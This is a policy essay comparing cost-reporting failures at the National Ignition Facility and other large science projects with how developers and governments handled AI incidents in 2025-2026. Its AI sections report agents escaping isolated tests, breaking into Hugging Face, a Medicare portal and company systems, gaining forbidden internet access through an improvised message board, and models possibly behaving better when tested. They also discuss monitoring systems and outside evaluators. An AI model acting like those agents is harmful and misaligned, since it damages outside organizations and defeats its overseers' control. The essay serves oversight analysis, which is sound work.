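The facility, a stadium-sized building at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses 192 laser beams to compress a tiny capsule of nuclear fuel. The department wanted it to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) reports that the estimated cost, including related research, rose from $2.1 billion in 1995 to $3.3 billion in the department's June 2000 estimate. GAO put the total at $3.9 billion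 because the department had left out the fuel target and supporting work at other laboratories.

The officials behind the original budget told the auditors they had recognized that the facility would cost more than planned. They had accepted the low budget because they believed Congress would not pay more, and because the project was so valuable to the laboratory's future. This is direct evidence of deliberate understatement, and the public record of the collider and Webb contains none. The budget also included a 15% contingency, although the department's guidelines suggested 20% to 40%.

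By the summer of 1998, the project's list of threats showed a possible overrun of $100 million. A deputy director of the laser program asked an engineer to investigate.

| Date | Inside the laboratory | Outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | Engineer tells the laser director that the project is $100–400 million over budget and 12–18 months late | An Energy Department office raises concerns with the program's managers, who do not act |
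| February 26 and March 4, 1999 | | Laboratory director tells congressional committees that the project is on budget and on schedule |
| March 14 | About two dozen senior project officials agree with the engineer | |
| March 29–30 | Engineer says the project needs $300 million and 18 months more; the laser director tells him to validate the results | Contractor's review praises the project's management; the department's project director asks the engineer about problems but hears few details |
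| May 24 | Engineer confirms his findings | |
| June 9–11 | Laboratory director learns of the overrun | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson publicly says the project is within budget and on time |
| June 23 | | Department headquarters receives a briefing |
| August | | Richardson learns of the problems |

Richardson learned of the overrun about eight months after the engineer first warned the laser director, and two months after praising the project in public. The department announced it in September.

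The NIF Council, a group of outside laser experts that the laboratory set up in 1996, could have shortened the delay. The laser director chose its members, wrote its charter and received its reports. Some members described themselves to GAO as "friendly advisers". The council gave useful technical advice but did not know about the cost problems for many months. In October 1999, after the overrun was public, it concluded that the original cost and schedule were unrealistic.

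Congress had asked for a more independent review, and the department hired a contractor, Lockwood Greene, to do it in early 1999. The contractor found no significant cost, schedule or technical problems and called the project "by far the best managed" government project it had reviewed. More than two dozen senior managers already knew otherwise, but nobody told the reviewers.

The department had also restricted the review by allowing too little time for a detailed examination and telling the contractor not to look at the supporting research, where much of the risk lay. The department's office at Livermore urged headquarters to discourage a second visit. A department manager and the laboratory's project manager then edited the draft before it went to Congress, and some of their changes played down unfinished research. The department later argued that the review took place before anyone had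 identified the cost problems. GAO replied that the laboratory's managers had known about them before the contractor's visits.

Other checks relied on the laboratory's own account. The department reviewed the laboratory's monthly and quarterly progress reports, which showed satisfactory progress until June. Department officials had suspected trouble since early 1999 but did not demand better reports or alert their superiors. As late as August, the laboratory rated its laser program "outstanding" in a self-assessment that helped determine the university's fee.

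All four explanations apply here. Senior officials said the project's managers had been overconfident, and the original budget was knowingly set low. The laser director said he had delayed reporting the problems to validate them first. That was reasonable in December or even March, but he did not report the results promptly once he had them. Other managers said it was not their place to report problems outside the laboratory. The department had only four technical staff on site to oversee the project, and all of them had other duties.

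The facility is a weak test of truly independent review, because neither the council nor the contractor was free to investigate and report. It is better evidence that an outside review can be called independent without being so. The reviewers of Webb in 2010 and 2018 had more freedom and found much more. But officials set aside useful independent estimates of both the collider and Webb, so freedom alone is not enough. Reviewers also need access to people who know about the trouble, control over their own report, and a recipient who has to answer it.

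Even a prompt and honest report would not have given Richardson the final price. The engineer's highest figure was $400 million, while the department's estimate of the construction cost rose by about $920 million between the 1997 baseline and June 2000. But Richardson could have ordered a full estimate in December 1998, when the department had spent less of the money.

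## When governments learned of trouble at AI developers, 2025 to 2026

Congress paid for the Super Collider and the Webb telescope, so it could withhold money until it got an answer. Governments do not fund frontier AI developers this way, so they cannot use the same threat to get information. In 2026 AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, broke into systems at several companies and at least one government. Some affected organizations did not find out for months.

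### What developers report, and to whom

The best-documented reports come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When it launches a model, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's safety tests and their results. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI also updates some of these results on a web page between launches. In May 2026 it announced a broader document on how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It has also written answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme in which developers describe how they manage risk.

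| Report | Written by | Received by | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | Public | At a model's launch |
| Safety framework | Developer | Public | Standing document, revised from time to time |
| EU safety and security report on a model | Developer | EU regulators | Developer considers an update at least every six months |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
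| Critical incident report | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | After an incident |
| Misalignment report | Developer | Public | As cases arise, at OpenAI since September 2026 |
| Government test | Government institute | The institute and the developer | By voluntary agreement |
| Outside assessment | Evaluators whom the developer admits | Developer in full, public in part | By contract |

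Developers write the first six of these about themselves. The reports still have some value. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a wide range of evidence for its risk assessments, including outside research, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. But the developer decides which tests to run and how to describe the results.

System cards also come too late for some problems. Developers publish them when they launch a model, but several of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing. One of the models involved was never meant for release, so it would not normally have had a system card.

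Government testers can find problems themselves. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI published the findings in September 2025, so a government office knew about the flaws before the public did. However, CAISI was testing a product that OpenAI had chosen to share, and the agreement would not necessarily reveal a problem in a private training run.

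### Dates of discovery and disclosure

Developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The table lists seven cases that became public between July and September 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Notice to those affected or to government | What prompted public disclosure |
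|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | October 2025 | Not established | Not established | OpenAI's first set of misalignment reports, September 16 |
| OpenAI agents shared files through a public website | April 2026 | Not established | Not established | The same reports |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test | May 2026 | Late July, from the testing firm | Google told authorities and the companies; dates not established | Press report; Google confirmed it on September 18 |
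| Anthropic's Claude entered three organizations' systems during tests | Months before disclosure | By late July | Not established | Anthropic's own announcement in July, after OpenAI's |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | Prime minister's announcement, September 23 |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 10–13 | Early signs in late May; full connection on July 20 | By July 21 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI its own role on July 21 |
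| OpenAI agents posted thousands of messages on a dormant wiki | Not established | Not established | Not established | Outside researchers' report, September 4 |

These cases may not be typical. The table can include only incidents that someone eventually disclosed, and the dates are probably not missing at random, since a company has more reason to publish a date that shows it acted quickly.

### The Medicare portal

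In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives his dates as June 18 for the access and September 10 for OpenAI's notice. The June date is in American time. In Australian time, which the September date uses, the agent entered the portal early on June 19, about 83 days before the notice.

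Emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament show how the time passed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence, which divides into three parts:

- 54 days from the breach to August 12, by which date OpenAI's security team had recorded it
- 29 days from that date to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare
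- nine days from the email until the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials knew

OpenAI may not have known about the breach during the first and longest period. It found the incident in a review of billions of past agent runs. The agency's systems had also missed the breach, and Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

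The second period is harder to defend. It may have lasted longer than 29 days, because OpenAI had a record by August 12 at the latest. The company might reasonably have spent some of that time confirming what the agent had reached, but an early, provisional warning would have let Services Australia check its own server at the same time.

OpenAI then sent its notice to an address where members of the public report security flaws. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had run instructions on the server and read parts of its internal files, but nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach four days later. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, though the government's own delay accounted for about a tenth of the time between the breach and his office learning of it.

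Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, but the public learned of it from the government. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test that was supposed to be isolated from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own discovery to July 19, when a security alert flagged unusual activity on its internal network. OpenAI's investigators connected the activity with Hugging Face on July 20, and the company announced its role the next day.

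Measured from July 20, OpenAI's disclosure took one day, the shortest interval in the table that can be calculated. But in late May, one of its internal teams had seen an agent use an improvised message board and gain forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Engineers rebuilt the affected system, and the company resumed the tests. At least seven weeks passed between the team's first observation and OpenAI's announcement.

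Most of the delay therefore happened inside OpenAI, before anyone had to decide whether to tell a government. Webb's managers had a similar problem with lists of threats that never reached the people setting the budget. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals and that it had escalated warnings poorly. It has since written clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a most-severe alert is false.

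OpenAI also said that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That system was not running on those tests. The estimate may be too favorable, because the company worked on its monitoring after studying this incident and knew what to look for.

Two nonprofits that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, carried out an outside investigation of the agents' behavior. They published their report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report and 36 days after the company admitted its involvement. The report gave governments a second account to compare with OpenAI's. But OpenAI had arranged the investigation, which began only after the incident was public, so it could not have shortened the original delay.

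### Google and Anthropic

In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during tests run by Irregular, a security company that several developers had hired. In late July, Irregular told the developers involved, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google confirmed the breaches on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

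Google said that it had notified authorities and made sure the three companies knew. It may therefore have told at least one government well before September, while it was still silent in public. Without the dates or the names of the authorities, outsiders cannot calculate the reporting lag.

ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it made no announcement because it thought its safety checks had worked as intended, since the model stopped in each case before doing further damage. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company did not believe the breaches required public disclosure.

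Google's argument is reasonable if disclosure is meant to warn people who might be harmed, but weaker if governments also need to know how often models leave their tests. An official trying to estimate that frequency would want reports of cases where the model stopped, just as an aviation regulator wants reports of near misses.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose to disclose similar events. In July it announced that Claude had entered three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Google, by contrast, waited at least seven weeks after hearing from Irregular. The cases differed, however, because Claude, unlike Gemini, continued after identifying the companies as real, ETV Bharat reports. Anthropic also made its announcement after OpenAI's, when the subject was already in the news. It later reported a fourth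 incident, after one of its researchers had resigned over safety.

### OpenAI's new framework for disclosure

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had hardly changed in a decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company also wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

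Eleven days later it published those standards in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

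| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, for example because it may involve outsiders | No fixed timetable |

OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone into the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach probably would have too, because it involved a foreign government's server. The framework sets its shortest deadlines for the simplest cases and no deadline for the cases governments are likely to care about most. Complex cases take longer to understand, but a company could set a deadline for a first notice and explain fully later.

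OpenAI was slow to disclose incidents before it adopted the framework. One of its first six reports under the framework described the October 2025 file upload about 11 months after it happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI said it had observed all six behaviors in the previous six months, so it may not have noticed this one until March 2026 or later. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often held findings until it published a system card or had several to release together.

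The framework mainly concerns publication. In September OpenAI was still developing proposals for a way to report incidents to the US government.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

Developers sometimes find a problem early enough to act on it. In September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem in time to avoid exposing customers to it, as a funder or regulator would hope.

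The case is a better example of early discovery than of early reporting, because the news came from a newspaper. It also shows that a developer can face up to bad test results without being legally required to. But OpenAI had already been under heavy public pressure for two months, so its decision may not show what it would have done under less pressure.

### What the law requires

Most of the American rules follow California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as an approach in which companies choose their own safety practices and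 disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar rules.

The next table compares the main deadlines in the American laws, as their governors signed or finalized them, and in the EU's code of practice, as published in 2025. Developers can follow that code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
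|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm; five for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
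| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| OpenAI's own framework | Misalignment, to the public | Six or 12 business days; none for complex cases | None |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Australia after recording the Medicare breach, nearly twice the limit in California's SB 53, though that limit probably would not have applied. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

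Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, a model could break into another company's systems without triggering the duty to report. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's breach. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought California had made a mistake by settling for a narrower law after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill.

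In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That would address the weak detection that left the Medicare breach unnoticed for weeks. But governments would still not learn of such conduct unless the law also required developers to report what they found.

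Governments could also learn of trouble from employees, who may see it long before their company reports it. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

The European rules call for regular reports as well as incident notices. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has promised to update a model's safety report if the model's capabilities change materially, and to consider an update at least every six months. That interval is long by the standards of 2026, since all the events from the agents' first message in May to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would fit within it.

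### States ask for the information themselves

In August, a coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI for transparency within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement described an experimental model as "released" in July, but OpenAI said the main model was for internal use only. "Released" may have been a loose choice of word, but the distinction matters because most existing reports concern models that the public can use.

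California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. On November 16 he sued the company. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his office's claim that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but had not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

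OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. It said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has tested the state's allegations. If the count of 80 is right, California knew roughly how many incidents there had been, which is more useful than knowing nothing, but without details it could not tell whether OpenAI had 80 trivial faults or several more cases like Hugging Face.

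Bonta sued under consumer protection and public nuisance law, not SB 53. His office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices. A lawsuit can compel a company to hand over internal records, but it is a slow way to learn about a problem. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI acknowledged the attack.

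### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have agreed to let outside researchers work inside their offices. These embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, because they would see evidence before the company decides what to publish. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

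OpenAI had already tried a small version from July 21 to August 11, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. This pilot was separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of the pilot's findings, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

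On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations for longer assessments. The blogger thezvi describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

| | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two | Six |
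| Length | Three weeks | Four months |
| Published results | Broad summary | Two reports |
| Removal of material | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Explaining gaps | Limited by the agreement | Apollo may say how redactions affect its conclusions |

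Apollo's terms are much better for outside readers, who would at least know when missing evidence had weakened a conclusion. But bad news could still be held back, because Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but only by describing in general terms how the refusal limits its findings.

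ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the other assignments. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models as they train. Goodfire plans to publish its findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators will not have the same access as employees. OpenAI's announcement instead connected the work with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies had signed the accord, which also covers internal controls and a board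 committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that broke its promises would risk its reputation but not a fine.

Developers object that evaluators with full access might later take trade secrets to a rival. Confidentiality agreements can reduce that risk, but they also make it harder for evaluators to send a government an urgent warning. Apollo has promised public reports, and if its four months began when OpenAI signed the agreement, its work would finish in mid-March 2027. Unless someone told officials earlier, they would learn of a serious finding at the same time as everyone else.

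Some lawmakers want to replace voluntary access with a legal duty. A bill under discussion in Congress would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, and the Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

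## What the two projects suggest for reporting AI risk

Governments might not learn much more about AI developers from a new reporting law. NASA headquarters received monthly and quarterly reports on Webb and still approved a budget that could not work. The failures at both projects suggest more specific rules about who makes an estimate, who reads it and when it is due. All of these rules have drawbacks, and some suit AI better than others.

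### Sending both estimates to the funder

The Energy Department and NASA each had an independent estimate well above the official price, but neither sent Congress the two figures together with an explanation of the difference. A rule could require an agency to send its funder the independent estimate on the same day as its own, with an item-by-item explanation of the gap.

Explaining how the two numbers differ matters as much as reporting the second one. When auditors objected that the collider's baseline left out $1.2 billion, department officials replied that their January 1991 report had disclosed examples of the excluded costs (Rezendes, 1993, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*). A legislator could have found some of the omissions in that report, but she would have had to know they were there and work out the total herself.

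A proper independent estimate takes time. The JWST Independent Comprehensive Review Panel suggested that NASA commission two in parallel, one inside the agency and one outside. A second estimate also gives a project's opponents a figure to quote, and it may be wrong, as the outside estimates of Webb's cost in 2008 and 2010 were.

For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an outside assessment of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The regulator would receive the full assessment along with the developer's own. In OpenAI's pilot with embedded evaluators, only the company has the full findings, and the public gets a summary.

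### Analysts and raw data

AIP reported that in 1993 a member of the House subcommittee that funded the Energy Department told a witness, "no one can challenge you, because we don't know a damn thing". The department was not much better able to challenge its own contractor. While the collider's cost system was unfinished, officials judged how much work was done partly from what task supervisors told them in meetings. GAO called these assessments subjective.

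The Webb panel wanted the project office, Goddard and the agency each to analyze the telescope's monthly figures in depth. This would duplicate some work, but no office had been clearly assigned the job before, so each could assume that another was doing it.

Britain already has government analysts who could assess developers' reports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Other governments would have to pay for similar staff and compete with developers to hire them.

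Raw data would be harder to handle than a subcontractor's cost report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs, far more than any office could read. Government analysts would need search tools and the right to choose their own samples, since a developer that picks the sample can leave out trouble without altering any records. Copies of the run logs would also attract thieves, so it may be safer for the analysts to work on the developer's premises.

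### Talking to employees alone

GAO could not interview employees privately at either project. A law could let reviewers speak to employees alone and forbid the employer to ask what they said.

Privacy will not help if nobody asks the right people. Webb had a team of astronomers who understood the telescope and whose careers did not depend on its budget reports. The 2010 panel heard many presentations, but nobody in them named the team as the source of any recommendation. The panel described the team's approach as "hands-off" and advised NASA to give the team a stronger independent voice.

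Reviewers who promise confidentiality will hear some rumors and grudges. The panel dealt with this by separating its factual findings from its assessments, which were opinions. It checked the findings with the people it had interviewed but took sole responsibility for the assessments. Reviewers of an AI developer could do the same. The company could correct a wrong date or a misread log, but it would not be allowed to rewrite the conclusion the way managers at the National Ignition Facility rewrote part of a reviewer's draft.

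### When a suspicion becomes a report

Rezendes testified that some of the collider's cost increases were known for more than two years before anyone recorded them. By June 1993 the department had approved the use of about $48 million of its $843 million contingency, so anyone who asked how much was gone could truthfully have been told 6%. But officials at the time considered another $600 million in cost increases realistic, which would have brought the total to $648 million, or 77% of the fund, unless the project found savings.

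A written rule could set the reporting deadline from when an employee first records a suspicion, rather than from when a manager confirms it. The first notice could briefly state what the employee saw, who might be affected and what is still unknown. Further reports would follow on fixed dates until someone resolved the question. Such a rule would have covered the threats behind Northrop Grumman's $90 million "surprise" in 2008 and the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026.

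The price of early reporting is false alarms. How many are worth accepting depends on the cost of handling a report and the harm that an early warning prevents:

Lowest probability worth reporting = cost of handling a report ÷ harm prevented if the problem is real.

Suppose looking into a report costs $20,000 of staff time, and early notice of a real breach prevents $2 million of damage. The threshold is then 1%, so officials would break even if 99 out of 100 reports were false. But the formula doesn't account for the possibility that officials who receive 99 false alarms may not read the next report carefully. An office with few analysts would need a higher threshold.

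### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

The Energy Department's Office of Energy Research, which was responsible for the collider, requested the 1990 assessment that HEPAP described as independent. AI developers have a similar influence over their reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers open their records, they usually negotiate a separate contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence when the review takes place, what it covers and what the reviewers publish.

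Even an honest reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid a fight over the current one. A public body could choose the reviewers, pay them from a levy on developers and set the terms of publication.

It is hard to find reviewers who are both independent and competent. The 2010 Webb panel could work quickly partly because its members knew NASA well. A ban on anyone with past ties to a developer would exclude many people who understand frontier models. Requiring reviewers to disclose those ties, and giving developers no part in appointing them, would be more practical.

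### Written answers to serious warnings

GAO published its February 1993 audit of the collider without written comments from the Energy Department, because the members of Congress who requested the audit did not want them. The chairman of the House science committee then asked the department to respond. Secretary O'Leary answered within a week in an eleven-page letter, according to AIP's *Dept. of Energy, Rep. George Brown Respond to GAO Report on SSC* (1993). The department disputed the audit, but in its own review that August it also warned of higher costs. A duty to respond can therefore produce little more than a prompt denial.

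An answer is more useful if readers can later check it. In early 1993 the department could have said that its forecast depended on the construction firm completing about 99 cents' worth of planned work for each further dollar spent. Congress could then have compared that figure with the monthly reports. NASA came closer in 2010, when it answered the Webb panel's recommendations one by one, so readers could see which it had accepted only "in principle".

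The answer should also come from someone with the power to act. Northrop Grumman's Webb manager reported to a vice president, four levels down from the chief executive, and the panel wanted the company's top managers more closely involved. A senior executive's time is expensive, and lawyers would probably help write every reply, so the duty should cover only warnings above a stated level of seriousness.

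### One company or a shared laboratory

These rules would work differently for a private company overseen by one government and for a laboratory that several governments paid for together.

| Rule | Company overseen by one state | Laboratory funded by several states |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate | Regulator and legislature receive it together | Every member government receives it on the same day |
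| Analysts | National institute | Joint office, with members free to send their own analysts |
| Private interviews | Law protects employees from their employer | Agreement also protects staff from their home governments |
| Deadline for reporting | Statute sets it | Founding agreement sets it |
| Reviewer | Regulator appoints and pays, using a levy | Council appoints and pays, from money the director does not control |
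| Written answer | Named executive answers, under threat of a penalty | Director answers any member that asks |

The government has no annual budget to withhold from a private company, so it needs another point at which the developer must get its approval. NASA's Confirmation Review is a possible template. A developer could need approval before releasing a model or giving an unreleased one wide access to computer systems. Some legislators want at least outside evaluation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, a House bill introduced on July 23, 2026.

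The regulator may not welcome bad news either. NASA's Astrophysics Division had other missions to protect, and a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals has a similar reason to prefer a reassuring report. The legislature should therefore get the outside estimate directly.

The closest precedents for a shared AI laboratory are CERN and ITER. Its member governments would control the money and could demand information as a condition of paying. But each government might leave the checking to the others, as Goddard and NASA headquarters did. They might also pay late. By December 1992 the Super Collider had received only about $15 million of the $1.7 billion sought from abroad. A review office that relied on voluntary contributions could therefore run short.

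If the governments that belonged to an AI laboratory made decisions by consensus, as CERN's council usually does, any one of them could block the release of a review. Each member should therefore get the full report without a vote. This carries a serious risk, because the members might be rivals and any of them could use a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks. The laboratory could let officials read the most dangerous details on its premises without giving them copies.

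### How AI risk differs from cost

When engineers and auditors disagree about a telescope's cost, they can state their estimates in dollars and compare them with an approved baseline and the record of earlier projects. AI risk has no unit, baseline or record of comparable quality.

The closest thing to a unit is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses this measure for hacking tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Recent models succeed so often that the institute can calculate a length only by limiting how much text they can process on each task. The measure also describes ability, not the chance of harm.

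To compare two assessments of a model, reviewers would have to compare answers to specific questions, such as whether the model can break into a defended network, and explain any difference in the assessments' tests or assumptions. Without a common unit, they could not express the gap as a single sum like $3.55 billion.

Rare disasters are especially hard to compare. Northrop Grumman's method of multiplying a threat's cost by its likelihood works reasonably well for a part that may fail a test. But if an AI accident would cause $1 trillion of damage, the result is $1 billion at a probability of one in 1,000 and $10 million at one in 100,000. Two competent experts could easily disagree by that much, and there is no record of past accidents to settle it. Webb had a milder version of this problem. Its threat lists mostly contained smaller items, and the Aerospace Corporation had to draw up a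 separate list of unlikely but serious ones.

Cost overruns usually grow over months, so the next report can partly make up for a missed one. But a dangerous AI ability may appear between two reports. AISI tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. In three of ten attempts, the newer version completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. The networks in these tests are small and undefended, so the result does not mean that the model could break into a well-protected company. But a system card written for the earlier version would already have been out of date. Developers should therefore report both on fixed dates and whenever a model changes materially.

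Test results also depend on how the test is run. AISI says its results understate what models can do because of its limit on text. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use if it can tell the two apart. The Webb reviewers never had to consider this, because a telescope mirror cannot detect that it is being tested. AI reviewers would need records of ordinary use as well as test scores.

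The case for secrecy is harder to dismiss in AI than it was at the collider, where officials removed most of the confidentiality markings after GAO finished its work. An AI developer may have sound reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but it could still tell a regulator how many incidents it had, how serious they were and when it discovered them.

### What a 27-month delay would mean for AI

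The Webb panel reported 27 months after the Confirmation Review. In that time the telescope's estimated life cycle cost rose about 30 percent, from nearly $5 billion to $6.5 billion. AI can change much more over the same period.

AISI estimated from METR's results that the length of software tasks frontier models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate:

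- Doublings in 27 months: 27 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 6.4.
- Growth in task length: 2^6.4 ≈ 86-fold, using the unrounded number of doublings.

If the best model at the start could handle tasks that take a skilled person one hour, the best model 27 months later could handle tasks that take 86 hours, or about two working weeks. Between quarterly reports, task length would grow only about 1.6-fold.

The calculation assumes that the trend holds, and AISI warns that its fitted curves are not predictions. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling every eight months for hacking tasks, and in February 2026 it estimated one every 4.7 months. The table includes the eight-month rate for comparison.

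| Time between reports | Growth if task length doubles every 4.2 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, California's usual limit for incidents | 1.08-fold | 1.04-fold |
| 3 months | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months, the EU interval for considering an update | 2.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 24 months, ITER's management assessment | 53-fold | 8-fold |
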